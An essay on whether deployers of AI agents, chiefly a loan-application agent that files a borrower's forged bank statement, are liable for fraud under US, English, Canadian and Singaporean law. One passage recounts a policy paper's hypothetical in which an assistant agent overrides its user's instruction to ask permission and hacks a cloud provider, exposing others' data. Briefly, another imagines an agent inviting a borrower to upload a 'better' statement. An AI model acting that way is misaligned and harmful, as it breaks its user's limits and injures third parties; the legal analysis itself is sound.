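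It is less clear that the manager is an active participant. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". A deployer would say it is in the shop owner's position. English courts have been less forgiving of indifference. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a driver that his lorry was overloaded. When the driver said he would take the risk, the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Board's conviction for aiding and abetting the driver's offence, although the operator had nothing to gain from the offence.

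In a criminal case, a deployer that knew about a particular forgery in time to act on it can be liable under the intent standard, at least if a court treats filing the statement as taking part in the fraud. Knowing only that forgery was common is not enough to make it liable under that standard.

### From copyright to fraud

*Cox* is the most favourable of these decisions to suppliers, but its reasoning is the hardest to apply to fraud. Thomas started from the Copyright Act, which does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. He declined to go beyond the Court's precedents, and he noted that the two forms of liability he recognised match those in patent law. This reasoning has little bearing on a lender's common-law claim against someone for assisting a fraud. In the United States, such claims usually fall under state law, and a federal ruling on copyright does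 not bind state courts on them.

The common-law test is also looser. Marquette University Law School's *Copyright and the Restatement of Torts* (2025) quotes the version that has stood since 1939, under which a person is liable if they know that someone else is breaching a duty and give substantial assistance. Most courts require the person to know of the wrong but not to intend to further it. The post predates the *Cox* ruling, and its author had filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to use this test in copyright cases too. Under the test, a lender that proved a manager knew the statement was forged would not also have to prove that the manager wanted the fraud to succeed.

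The reasoning in *Cox* may apply better to claims under a fraud statute that does not mention people who assist. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that private investors could not sue people for aiding and abetting under the main federal securities fraud provision, because its text did not provide for such suits.

Trademark law is an intermediate case. It resembles fraud in one respect, because a counterfeit label also deceives people. Under trademark law, a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Ochoa notes that, apart from the words "has reason to know", this is virtually the standard the Court has just rejected for copyright, and predicts that defendants will attack it. Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues also expect *Cox* to have significant implications for trademarks.

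The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has eased its approach to AI toolmakers but has not made intent a condition of liability. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews, and some subscribers generated tens of thousands of them. Hogan Lovells' *In Rare Move FTC Sets Aside Rytr Order for Burdening AI Innovation* recounts that the FTC alleged the feature's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers. In December 2024 Rytr accepted an order banning it from offering the feature. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports that the agency now compares a neutral AI tool to pencils and printers, but would still hold a business liable if it "knows, or has reason to know" that people will use its product unlawfully.

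These decisions concern liability for someone else's wrong, and they also leave open whether a supplier can be liable for its own carelessness. A federal statute blocks negligence claims against gunmakers, so Mexico had to argue that they aided and abetted crimes. In *Taamneh* the Court acknowledged that the family's argument might have been stronger if they could have identified a separate duty to remove the content. Anyone who thinks a deployer should be liable only if it intended the fraud also has to argue against a duty of care, and *Cox* offers little support for that argument.

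### Three deployers

Suppose the borrower gives her forged statement to a general assistant that drafts letters, plans trips and fills in whatever forms users provide. Under the rule in *Cox*, the assistant's deployer is about as safe from liability as Cox was, because the assistant has many lawful uses.

That safety may not cover every part of the product, though. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, a group of authors allege that the chipmaker NVIDIA offered customers a toolkit for building AI models that included scripts for downloading a dataset containing pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that a federal court in California let the claim proceed in May 2026. Although the toolkit had many lawful uses, the scripts plausibly had none. The court decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. On the same reasoning, a company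 offering a general assistant could face a similar claim if the assistant included a feature for imitating a chosen bank's statements.

The loan-application agent does only one job, but that job is lawful and presumably most of its users upload real statements, so the agent is not tailored to fraud. The rule in *Cox* would therefore protect the deployer unless it encouraged the borrower to cheat, apparently even if a lender had already complained about her.

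Sotomayor's approach might not excuse the deployer. She excused Cox because it could not tell from a notice who had infringed. A loan account normally belongs to one named person, who uploaded a particular file, so a deployer that received a complaint about a forged statement would know whom to suspect. It still wouldn't know that the borrower's next statement was forged too, and whether another forgery was substantially certain would depend on how often the borrower had forged statements before.

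Advertisements for the third agent promise to get any paperwork approved. This could be an invitation to commit fraud or a boast about patience with tedious forms, so the slogan alone probably proves little. The Court in *Grokster* relied on combined evidence that the companies had aimed at a known market for infringement, had not tried to filter out infringement, and earned more advertising revenue as use of the software grew. The lack of filtering would not have been enough on its own. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts that claimants will keep looking for this kind of evidence in product design, marketing and internal communications.

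The prosecution of Backpage, a website known for prostitution advertisements, illustrates strong evidence of intent. According to Just Security, staff removed explicit references to sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own moderators. Several executives pleaded guilty or were convicted under a statute that requires specific intent. Just Security points to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around the crime. By those measures, a company would be in serious difficulty if its paperwork agent told the borrower that her balance was $3,000 too low and invited her to upload a "better" statement. Its position would be worse still if it advertised to people whom banks had just turned down and charged only when a loan went through.

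### Open services and ignored warnings

The best argument for requiring intent is that suppliers would otherwise be too cautious. If knowledge were enough for liability, Cox's safest course would have been to disconnect whole households, and perhaps a hospital, over accusations it couldn't check. Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, argues that the ruling protects innovation by concentrating liability on the people most responsible for the harm. Ochoa would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, but agrees that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement and that the majority's rule is at least clear. If the deployer of a general assistant feared liability for every bad document, it might inspect whatever its users pasted in or refuse to handle forms at all, and most of the burden would fall on honest users.

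This argument is much weaker for the loan agent. Its deployer can decline to file one document, which its system has already read to copy out the balance, and the borrower can still apply to the lender herself. A deployer worried about damages might well refuse some honest applicants. That is a real harm to someone about to lose a house, but a smaller one than the loss of internet access that Cox's subscribers faced.

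The main weakness of the intent standard is that it lets a supplier ignore warnings. Cox could receive repeated notices about the same connection and keep collecting the monthly fee. In 2014 American prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. According to Just Security, they alleged that officials had repeatedly warned FedEx and that it kept shipping even after learning of pharmacy owners' arrests and convictions. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx intended illegal distribution, and had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with the company regularly but never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies.

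Defenders of the standard reasonably reply that a warning is only an accusation, and that a rule making suppliers act on every warning would give the senders a great deal of power. They also point out that ignored warnings can still count as evidence of intent when there is other evidence, as they did against the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*. At least one court has gone further since *Cox*. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that Twitter had done nothing about more than 100 notices concerning specific images. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, a federal court in California let the claims proceed, partly because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The ruling came at an early stage of the case, and is hard to reconcile with Thomas's view that failing to act does not show intent.

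Neither reply helps a lender much when it deals with a loan agent. Cox's fault, if any, was failing to disconnect people, whereas the loan company's system acts each time it files a statement. Suppose one lender tells the company, with proof, that a borrower's last statement was forged. The company files her next one with a different lender without checking it, because it earns a fee on every application. It doesn't want her to commit fraud, so on this view it owes the second lender nothing. If it also took care not to find out, many courts would treat that wilful blindness as knowledge, but knowledge still isn't intent. A defender of the view can say that legislators should impose a duty on such companies if they want one, or that the second lender should have checked the statement itself, although the company has reason to suspect this borrower and the second lender has no particular reason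 to.

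## The view that a deployer answers for what it knew or chose not to know

On the third view, a deployer that files a statement it knows to be forged shares responsibility for the fraud, even if it would have preferred the borrower to be honest. But managers will rarely have proof that a particular statement is false, and those who suspect it can often avoid finding out. How many deployers this view covers therefore depends on what courts accept as knowledge, which in most common-law countries includes wilful blindness of this kind.

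### Wilful blindness in American law

The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend. When they declined, he offered $100 for driving a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it didn't sound right to him. Jewell accepted, and border officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. An agent testified that Jewell had admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car. Jewell had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the boot, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. He had also noticed an empty space in the boot but did not examine it.

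The offences required Jewell to have acted "knowingly". The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict him even if he was unaware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance resulted entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that people commonly say they know things they are not quite certain of, and that a courier who deliberately stays ignorant is as culpable as one who looks. It also expected drug traffickers to exploit any rule that excused the ignorant courier.

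A deployer could do the software equivalent of Jewell's half-hearted search by installing a check that confirms only that an uploaded file opens properly, then later citing that check as evidence of care. The check would be a weak defence if the deployer's managers had chosen it because they expected it to miss forgeries.

The majority drew on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows of a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". The section applies only to existing facts, such as the falsity of a bank statement that the borrower altered before the agent filed it, and not to future results, such as the lender's eventual loss. It does not require that the person tried to avoid the truth, so a manager who was nearly sure that a statement was forged and filed it anyway would count as knowing.

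Judge Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented, partly because the jury instruction omitted both the high probability and the exception for honest belief. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may decide not to look inside until he gets home, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both points and bars a jury from finding knowledge if the defendant was simply careless or foolish.

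The U.S. Supreme Court set out its own test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to look for patents its fryer might infringe, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's, and he missed SEB's patent. To win, SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew the sales it encouraged would infringe a patent, but SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued one of Pentalpha's customers.

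A lower court had ruled that Pentalpha's deliberate indifference to a known risk was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose. It required that a defendant believe a fact is highly likely to exist and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha still lost, largely because the Court could think of no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare an excuse. A deployer that hired an auditor to test its loan agent, but held back files its own staff found suspicious, would have similar trouble explaining why.

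Neither recklessness nor negligence meets the Court's test. Recklessness is enough for some offences, though it can be hard to prove. Just Security describes the trial of Ford for reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw, but an Indiana jury acquitted the company. A California jury did convict Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. In a fraud case, a prosecutor who proved only that the loan company had taken a risk would probably fail, even if the company had received many warnings about forgery in general.

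### Suspicion in English and Canadian law

English judges speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the Battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew was there. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). In 1990 an engine-room fire wrecked the ship *Star Sea*. The insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had knowingly sent it to sea with defective fire dampers and a master who did not know how to use its fire-fighting gas. Two other ships under the same management had already had serious engine-room fires, so the owners had some reason to investigate. The owners won because none of the people whose knowledge counted as theirs had suspected either problem.

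Lord Scott required a suspicion that certain facts may exist and a decision not to take any step to confirm them. This test is stricter than it sounds when compared with one requiring belief in a high probability. Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) explains that the *Star Sea* case requires the suspicion to be firmly grounded, and that a negligent failure to investigate is not enough. A court can still consider weaker suspicions, along with the other evidence, when deciding whether someone was dishonest. The defendant does not need to know exactly how the fraud works. According to Macfarlanes' *A guide to secondary liability*, a claimant alleging dishonest assistance only has to show that the defendant knew the wrongdoer was doing something they were not allowed to do.

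Canada's Supreme Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness in *Sansregret* (1985). A reckless person sees a danger and goes ahead, while a wilfully blind person sees a need to inquire but chooses not to because he does not want to know the truth. The court considered wilful blindness again in *Briscoe* (2010). According to Law Times, a Canadian legal newspaper, Briscoe briefly held a victim, told her to be quiet, and stood by while others raped and murdered her. He told the police that he hadn't wanted to know what the others were planning. The trial judge acquitted him without considering wilful blindness, and the Supreme Court agreed that he should face a new trial.

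The court's wording, which O'Connell (2017) reproduces in *Sentencing*, requires an active decision not to inquire, not just a failure to inquire. But the boundary with recklessness is still contested. York University's *Prosecutorial Pragmatism in R. v. Briscoe* (2010) suggests that recklessness alone might have been enough to convict Briscoe.

The national versions also differ over motive. In *Heredia* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors need not prove that a defendant's motive for avoiding the truth was to have a defence later, although a judge may tell jurors to consider an innocent reason, such as fear for her safety. In the *Star Sea* case, Lord Clyde thought there had to be "a conscious reason for blinding the eye", and the Canadian court described a decision made to avoid knowing. A deployer that stopped reading fraud reports purely to save money might therefore face more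 legal risk in Los Angeles than in London or Toronto.

### Whether deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge

Imagine two managers at the loan company, each with an unopened report on the borrower's statement. The first opens the report, reads that the statement is forged, and files the statement anyway. The second is almost sure the statement is forged, but files it without opening the report so that he can later deny knowing. Both are willing to help deceive the lender for a fee, and the second is also preparing to mislead a court.

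Glanville Williams, whom the Ninth Circuit quoted in *Jewell*, gave the main argument for treating wilful blindness like knowledge. He wrote that a finding of wilful blindness is in effect a finding that the defendant "intended to cheat the administration of justice". He also thought that judges tended to forget how narrow the doctrine was, and that any wider version would be indistinguishable from negligence.

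Kennedy dissented again in *Global-Tech*, 35 years after *Jewell*, this time alone. He objected that someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that judges should not rewrite a statute that requires knowledge. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. For example, he thought it far from obvious that a lawyer who knowingly arranges perjury is no worse than one who avoids learning that a client is lying.

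Kennedy cited Douglas Husak and Craig Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994). They argued that deliberate ignorance is only sometimes as culpable as knowledge, and that even then a court has no authority to convict under a statute that requires knowledge. They also questioned whether wilful ignorance requires a high probability. In one of their examples, a drug dealer sends out three couriers with identical suitcases, tells them that two contain no drugs, and forbids them to look inside. Each courier has reason to think his own suitcase is probably clean, yet the one with the drugs still seems wilfully ignorant. The same could be true of a manager who knew that a third of one broker's clients sent in forged statements and told staff not to look closely at those clients' statements.

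David Luban, a legal ethicist whose *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) Kennedy also cited, thought motive mattered. He distinguished foxes, who mean to go ahead whatever the truth is and want deniability, from ostriches, who avoid the truth because they might have to stop if they learned it. The fox seems at least as bad as someone who knows. The ostrich may be less bad, because he might have done the right thing if forced to look. For the loan company, a court could ask whether the manager would have filed the statement if he had opened the report, and emails about earlier forgeries might provide evidence.

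Alexander Sarch defends part of the traditional rule in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He argues that deliberate ignorance can be as culpable as knowledge if the person has seriously breached a duty to find out before acting. This leaves room for good reasons not to look. A deployer might limit what its staff can read because bank statements reveal people's medical bills and political donations, and it would be odd to equate that with helping a forger. But privacy does not explain why a manager would leave a report about one suspicious balance unopened. If reading the report would take a few minutes and the lender stands to lose $40,000, the argument for treating the manager as if he knew is strong.

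### Knowing that some documents are forged

A lender will usually find it harder to show that anyone at the deployer suspected this particular statement. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about websites that handle millions of items.

In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller Tiffany sued the auction site because sellers were using it to sell counterfeit silver jewellery. More than 70 per cent of the items Tiffany bought on the site as a test were fake, although the trial judge found flaws in its method. eBay generally removed listings promptly when Tiffany reported them. A federal appeals court in New York ruled for eBay on the claim that it had contributed to trademark infringement. It held that a service provider is liable for this only if it has some knowledge of which particular listings infringe or will infringe. A provider that suspects its users of infringement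 must not deliberately avoid learning about particular sales, but the court found that eBay hadn't done that.

In 2012 the same court considered a lawsuit by Viacom and others against YouTube over clips from their programmes. YouTube relied on copyright law's safe harbour, which does not protect a company that knows of infringing material and fails to remove it promptly. Its employees had estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that this estimate was not enough to remove the protection without knowledge of specific clips, partly because a company can only remove material it can identify. But it sent the case back because some internal emails had mentioned particular clips and because YouTube might have been wilfully blind to specific infringements. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the parties settled the next year.

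These rulings protect a loan company that knows only that some of its customers are forgers. However, the practical reason for them is weaker in the loan company's case. eBay never handled the jewellery, and nobody could have watched everything on YouTube. The loan agent reads every statement, so its deployer could examine a suspicious one without a lender pointing it out.

The rulings are also hard to reconcile with the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge as awareness of a high probability. If a manager believed that 70 per cent of uploaded statements were forged, he would have to think that any given statement was probably forged, and under that definition he might count as knowing about every forgery he filed. Perhaps courts are reluctant to find knowledge from a statistic alone. A loan agent with that proportion of forgeries would also raise a separate problem, because it would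 start to look like a product tailored to fraud.

At more realistic rates, a warning about one file makes a large difference. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 statements a month and 200 of them, or 2 per cent, are forged. If a check flags 200 statements and 150 of those are forgeries, a flagged statement has a 75 per cent chance of being forged. A manager who knows this can hardly deny believing there is a high probability of forgery. But if the check has to flag 2,000 statements to catch the same 150 forgeries, the chance is only 7.5 per cent. Courts don't do this arithmetic, but it shows that an alert doesn't automatically give the manager knowledge of a forgery. That depends on how often the alerts are right and whether the manager knows this.

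English law reaches a similar result by requiring a suspicion about specific facts. In *Stanford International Bank v HSBC* (2021), liquidators sued HSBC over accounts it had held for a bank that was a Ponzi scheme. CMS's *Quincecare and turning a blind eye* recounts their allegation that HSBC had recklessly let a culture develop in which staff missed or ignored red flags. The liquidators could not identify any employee who had suspected the fraud and decided not to ask about it.

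The Court of Appeal rejected the claim of dishonest assistance without a trial. Gatehouse Chambers' *Corporate dishonesty* (2021) explains that the court thought the liquidators were really alleging gross negligence, which can never amount to dishonesty. The court also refused to apply a looser test to large companies, so at least one human being at the company must have been dishonest. This makes it hard to sue a deployer whose staff each saw too little to become suspicious.

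### Statutes that cover deliberate ignorance

Some American legislation names deliberate ignorance separately from knowledge, which avoids the dispute over whether one is really a form of the other. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which requires much less than intent, prohibits giving substantial assistance to a seller or telemarketer when the helper "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the seller or telemarketer is breaking certain provisions of the rule.

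The FTC invoked the rule when it sued Walmart in 2022. Fraudsters had been persuading people to send them money through the transfer services in Walmart's shops. The FTC alleged that Walmart knew about the fraud, trained its staff poorly, and for years had staff pay out transfers even when they suspected fraud. Walmart called the suit baseless. A judge dismissed parts of the case, and Walmart settled in 2025 for $10 million, so no trial established what the company knew or avoided knowing.

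If the allegation about payouts was true, it came closer to showing specific knowledge than anything in the eBay case, because a cashier would have suspected the particular transfer they were handling. A loan company that told its staff to file statements they thought were forged would be doing much the same. The rule would not cover that company, since the borrower isn't a telemarketer, but a legislature could use the same wording in a law about AI agents.

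The False Claims Act, which covers false claims for federal money, goes further. It defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, as well as deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether information is true. It requires no proof of specific intent to defraud, and it also applies to anyone who causes someone else to make a false claim. A deployer whose agent submitted claims for federal grants could therefore be liable even if nobody there thought any particular document was probably forged.

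During the pandemic, the online lender Kabbage processed government-backed relief loans for small businesses. The Justice Department alleged that Kabbage removed steps from its usual checks to handle more applications and earn more fees, relied on automated tools that were poor at identifying fraud, and discouraged its reviewers from asking borrowers for supporting information. Kabbage, by then bankrupt, settled in 2024. These allegations fit reckless disregard much more easily than *Global-Tech*'s test for wilful blindness, which would be hard to meet because weak checks across thousands of files do not show a belief that any one file was fraudulent.

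### Five deployers

In each case below, a borrower uploads a forged statement, the agent files it and the lender loses $40,000. The tests in the table establish only whether the deployer knew, or counts as having known, that the statement was forged. An American lender would also have to show that the deployer substantially assisted the fraud, and state courts disagree about whether wilful blindness can replace actual knowledge in such claims. English law is harder on the lender. Dishonest assistance concerns breaches of trust and similar duties, and under *Crédit Lyonnais v ECGD* (1999) a company that knowingly makes someone else's deceit easier is not jointly liable for it unless the two shared a common design.

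| Deployer | American test (*Global-Tech*) | English test (*Star Sea*) | Facts likely to decide the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no warning | Not met | Not met | Whether any employee had reason to doubt this borrower |
| Never installed a check | Probably not met | Probably not met | Why managers decided against one |
| Switched a check off after it found forgeries | Uncertain | Uncertain | Whether those forgeries pointed to this statement |
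| Left alerts unread | Uncertain | Uncertain | Who chose to ignore them, and how accurate that person thought they were |
| Heard from a lender that this borrower is a forger | Probably met if it took steps to avoid the truth | Probably met if it decided not to ask | How credible the warning was and what the deployer did next |

The first deployer knew only in general that forgery happens. Its position would change if the borrower had asked a human helpdesk employee whether anyone would notice that she had edited the balance, and the employee had let the application go ahead.

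*The Gloria* (1935), a shipping case, is the best guide to the second deployer. The judge thought that an owner who had reason to believe his ship was unseaworthy, and deliberately avoided an examination, might count as knowing, but that an owner who merely failed to take precautions against the possibility would not. The American test also requires deliberate actions to avoid the truth, and failing to buy software probably isn't one. An email rejecting a cheap check because "we'd have to turn people away" would help the lender prove avoidance. But the lender would still have to show that managers thought this particular statement was probably forged, so a negligence claim would suit it better.

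The third deployer may escape liability for the same reason as the second, although its conduct looks much worse because it deliberately switched off a working check. If the check had found forgeries in 2 per cent of files, the deployer's managers had no particular reason to suspect the next borrower. The deployer would be much more likely to be liable if most of the forgeries had come through one broker and this borrower was another of that broker's clients, or if the check had already flagged her own statement. The managers' motive could also matter, especially in England and Canada, where evidence that they switched the check off because it kept crashing would help the deployer.

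Even if an argument of wilful blindness fails, turning off a safeguard can be evidence of intent, which is more serious. Just Security lists Backpage's artificial cap on how many alerts it sent to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as part of the evidence of intent in the website's prosecution.

A court would have to find out why nobody at the fourth deployer read the alerts. If the alerts went to an inbox that everyone had forgotten, the company was careless, and *Stanford* suggests that carelessness on any scale is not dishonesty. If a manager knew that three-quarters of the alerts were right and told staff not to open them, the company could meet both tests for each flagged statement.

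A lender may at least be able to get such a case to trial. In *Larsson v Revolut*, a fraud victim sent money to accounts at the payment company Revolut that he believed were his own. Comsure's *Two fraud claims, one lesson* reports that the payment messages named him as the beneficiary, but the accounts were in the fraudsters' names. Revolut credited several payments before it noticed the problem and stopped the last one. The judge held that Revolut had no contractual duty to check the names, but refused to dismiss the claim of dishonest assistance because evidence might emerge that Revolut had known of the fraud or turned a blind eye. Unlike the liquidators in *Stanford*, a lender suing over unread alerts could also point to one file, one borrower and the employees responsible for reading the alerts.

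This view fits the fifth deployer best. The lender's message concerns a named borrower and arrives before the agent files her next statement. It is still an accusation, and a copy of the earlier forgery with a letter from the bank that supposedly issued it would carry more weight than a rival's anonymous email. A manager who has that proof and still files the new statement unchecked does so despite a firmly grounded suspicion about a specific person.

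The American and English tests might then give different results. In England it would be enough that the manager decided not to ask. In *Global-Tech*, the U.S. Supreme Court criticised the lower court for not requiring active efforts to avoid the truth, so an American deployer that simply did nothing could argue that it was not wilfully blind. It would lose that argument if the manager had exempted the borrower from routine review or told staff not to reply to the lender. The argument would not be available under the Model Penal Code, which requires only awareness of a high probability.

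A company can also be liable through one employee's wilful blindness. A case note from Hailsham Chambers, a set of London barristers, describes a man who repeatedly turned a blind eye to obvious causes of concern. Even after the claimant's solicitors had alerted him to potential claims, he certified to a prospective lender that he had no suspicion of criminal conduct. The defendant was vicariously liable for his conduct. He had also been actively dishonest at times, so the case does not rest on wilful blindness alone.

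The fifth deployer can protect itself by asking. Suppose it phones the bank named on the new statement, using a number it found independently, and a clerk mistakenly confirms the balance. The manager now honestly believes the statement is genuine, so under either test the deployer did not know of the forgery, even though the lender lost its money.

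## The view that a deployer answers for checks it should have made

A deployer that never installed a check would probably escape liability under the third view, because nobody there suspected this borrower. The fourth view would hold it liable if a reasonably careful loan business would have caught the forgery. The lender would normally sue in negligence. The hardest part may be showing that the deployer owed the lender a duty of care, which comes before any argument about how good the checks were.

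### Duties to strangers who lose only money

Courts readily find a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but they are slower to protect people from purely financial loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The Court of Appeal let the factory's owner recover for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the lost profit on four more melts it would have completed without the power cut.

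In the best-known American case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified a rubber importer's balance sheet without noticing that its books included about $700,000 of fictitious debts owed to the importer. Ultramares, a lender, relied on the balance sheet and lost the money it lent the importer. Judge Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he sent the fraud claim back for a new trial, since a jury might find that the accountants had no genuine belief in what they certified.

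The lender's claim against the deployer is also difficult because the borrower did the lying. The law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's wrong, even when they easily could. In *Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006), the tax authority obtained court orders freezing two companies' accounts and notified the bank, which carelessly let more than £2 million leave. The House of Lords held that the bank owed the authority no duty of care. The bank knew who would lose the money and could have stopped the payments, but it had not taken on any responsibility towards the authority.

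A defendant can take on such responsibility by giving information that it knows a particular person will rely on, as the House of Lords accepted in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). This helps the lender somewhat, because the deployer's agent sends the application to one named lender for one loan of a known size. Cardozo's worry about an indeterminate class therefore hardly arises.

However, the agent is acting for the borrower, and people don't usually rely on the other side's representative to protect them. In *Steel v NRAM* (2018), a borrower's solicitor carelessly told a lender that a loan was being repaid in full. The lender gave up its security and lost about £370,000. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty of care, because the lender could have checked its own file and the solicitor had no reason to expect that it wouldn't. The lender in the loan example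 is in a better position, since its own file would not show the borrower's real savings, although it could have asked her bank.

All this would change if the deployer told lenders that it had verified each applicant's savings, or if lenders paid it to do so. A disclaimer would weaken the case for liability. In *Hedley Byrne*, the bank that gave the careless reference escaped liability because it had said it gave the reference "without responsibility".

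American courts have disagreed in cases about forged credit applications. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), an impostor had obtained credit cards in Huggins's name, and South Carolina's highest court held that the banks owed no duty to a stranger whose identity had been stolen. In *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007), a federal court applying Tennessee law let a similar claim proceed, reasoning that a card issuer should use reasonable and cost-effective methods to verify applications. *Wolfe* gives some support to a duty to check documents, but its claimant was an individual who never saw the application. The lender in the loan example received the forged statement and is in the business of assessing such documents.

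### Negligence in the British and Singaporean papers

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to apply negligence law to AI much as they do elsewhere. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The Taskforce thinks a duty is more likely when the software is more specialised. A&O Shearman reports its example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans, whose developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. A loan agent is similarly specialised, and its deployer should know that some borrowers upload forgeries. It is less clear that the forgeries would be hard for a lender to detect, because the lender can examine the attached statement as easily as the deployer can. The lender's case would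 be stronger if the agent sent only the balance, because the lender then couldn't check the document for signs of forgery such as an altered typeface.

The Taskforce also suggests that when a chatbot makes a careless statement, courts should look for carelessness in the design, testing and deployment that allowed the output, rather than in the output itself, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. A lender would therefore argue that the managers were careless in letting the agent file statements unchecked.

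Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's exception for misuse that a deployer should have prevented, but this exception does not settle the matter for the lender. Whether a deployer "should" have prevented misuse depends on whether it had a duty to do so, and under *Customs and Excise* the power to prevent a loss is not enough to create a duty.

Singapore's courts apply the same test for a duty of care whatever kind of loss the claimant suffered. Under *Spandeck* (2007), they consider whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough to each other (proximity), and whether any policy reason weighs against a duty. IMDA uses a hypothetical case to explore how the test would work for an AI agent.

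In IMDA's hypothetical, Company Y offers a personal assistant, and a user, Alice, tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She has instructed it to ask before accessing sensitive data that she has not authorised. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud provider, Z, whose servers are down for maintenance. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into Z. The attack causes further downtime and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft.

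The paper's working group thought it foreseeable that carelessness could cause damage, but doubted that Y was close enough to the victims to owe them a duty, because a duty to Z and its customers would amount to a duty to the world at large. One argument for a duty anyway was that companies build these products for use at scale, and people already expect them to patch security flaws. Some members also thought that an actor with more control over an agent was closer to the agent's potential victims.

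The loan agent's deployer is closer to its victim than Y was to Z. It sends each application to a lender and could list the lenders it deals with, whereas Y could not have guessed that its agent would attack Z. The type of loss is also easier to foresee, because a lender losing money on a borrower who lied about her savings is an ordinary risk of lending. In Y's case, the group wondered whether hacking a cloud provider was too abnormal an escalation from booking a class for Y to be liable.

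The hypothetical is less useful for deciding what the deployer should have done. The paper suggests that Y could have tested whether its agent follows instructions and given Alice ways to oversee it. These measures are meant for cases where the user is honest and the agent disobeys. In the loan example, the agent obeys, and better oversight would only help the borrower make sure the forged page went through.

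### Breach and causation

American judges have sometimes put the standard of care as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss, it is negligent to omit the precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The loan agent in the earlier example reads 10,000 statements a month, and the check catches 150 forgeries. Suppose one in ten of those forgeries would have cost a lender $40,000. The check then prevents 15 losses, or $600,000 a month, and at $2 a statement it costs $20,000. The true burden is higher, because someone has to investigate the alerts and the check will delay some honest applicants, but it would have to be 30 times higher before omitting the check stopped being negligent. Now suppose a general assistant reads 10,000 documents a month and only one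 is a forged bank statement. On the same assumptions, the check prevents an average loss of $3,000 a month for the same $20,000, so omitting it is not negligent.

Courts rarely have figures this good, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. The sums still show why a duty to check could apply to the deployer of a loan agent but not to the deployers of most general assistants.

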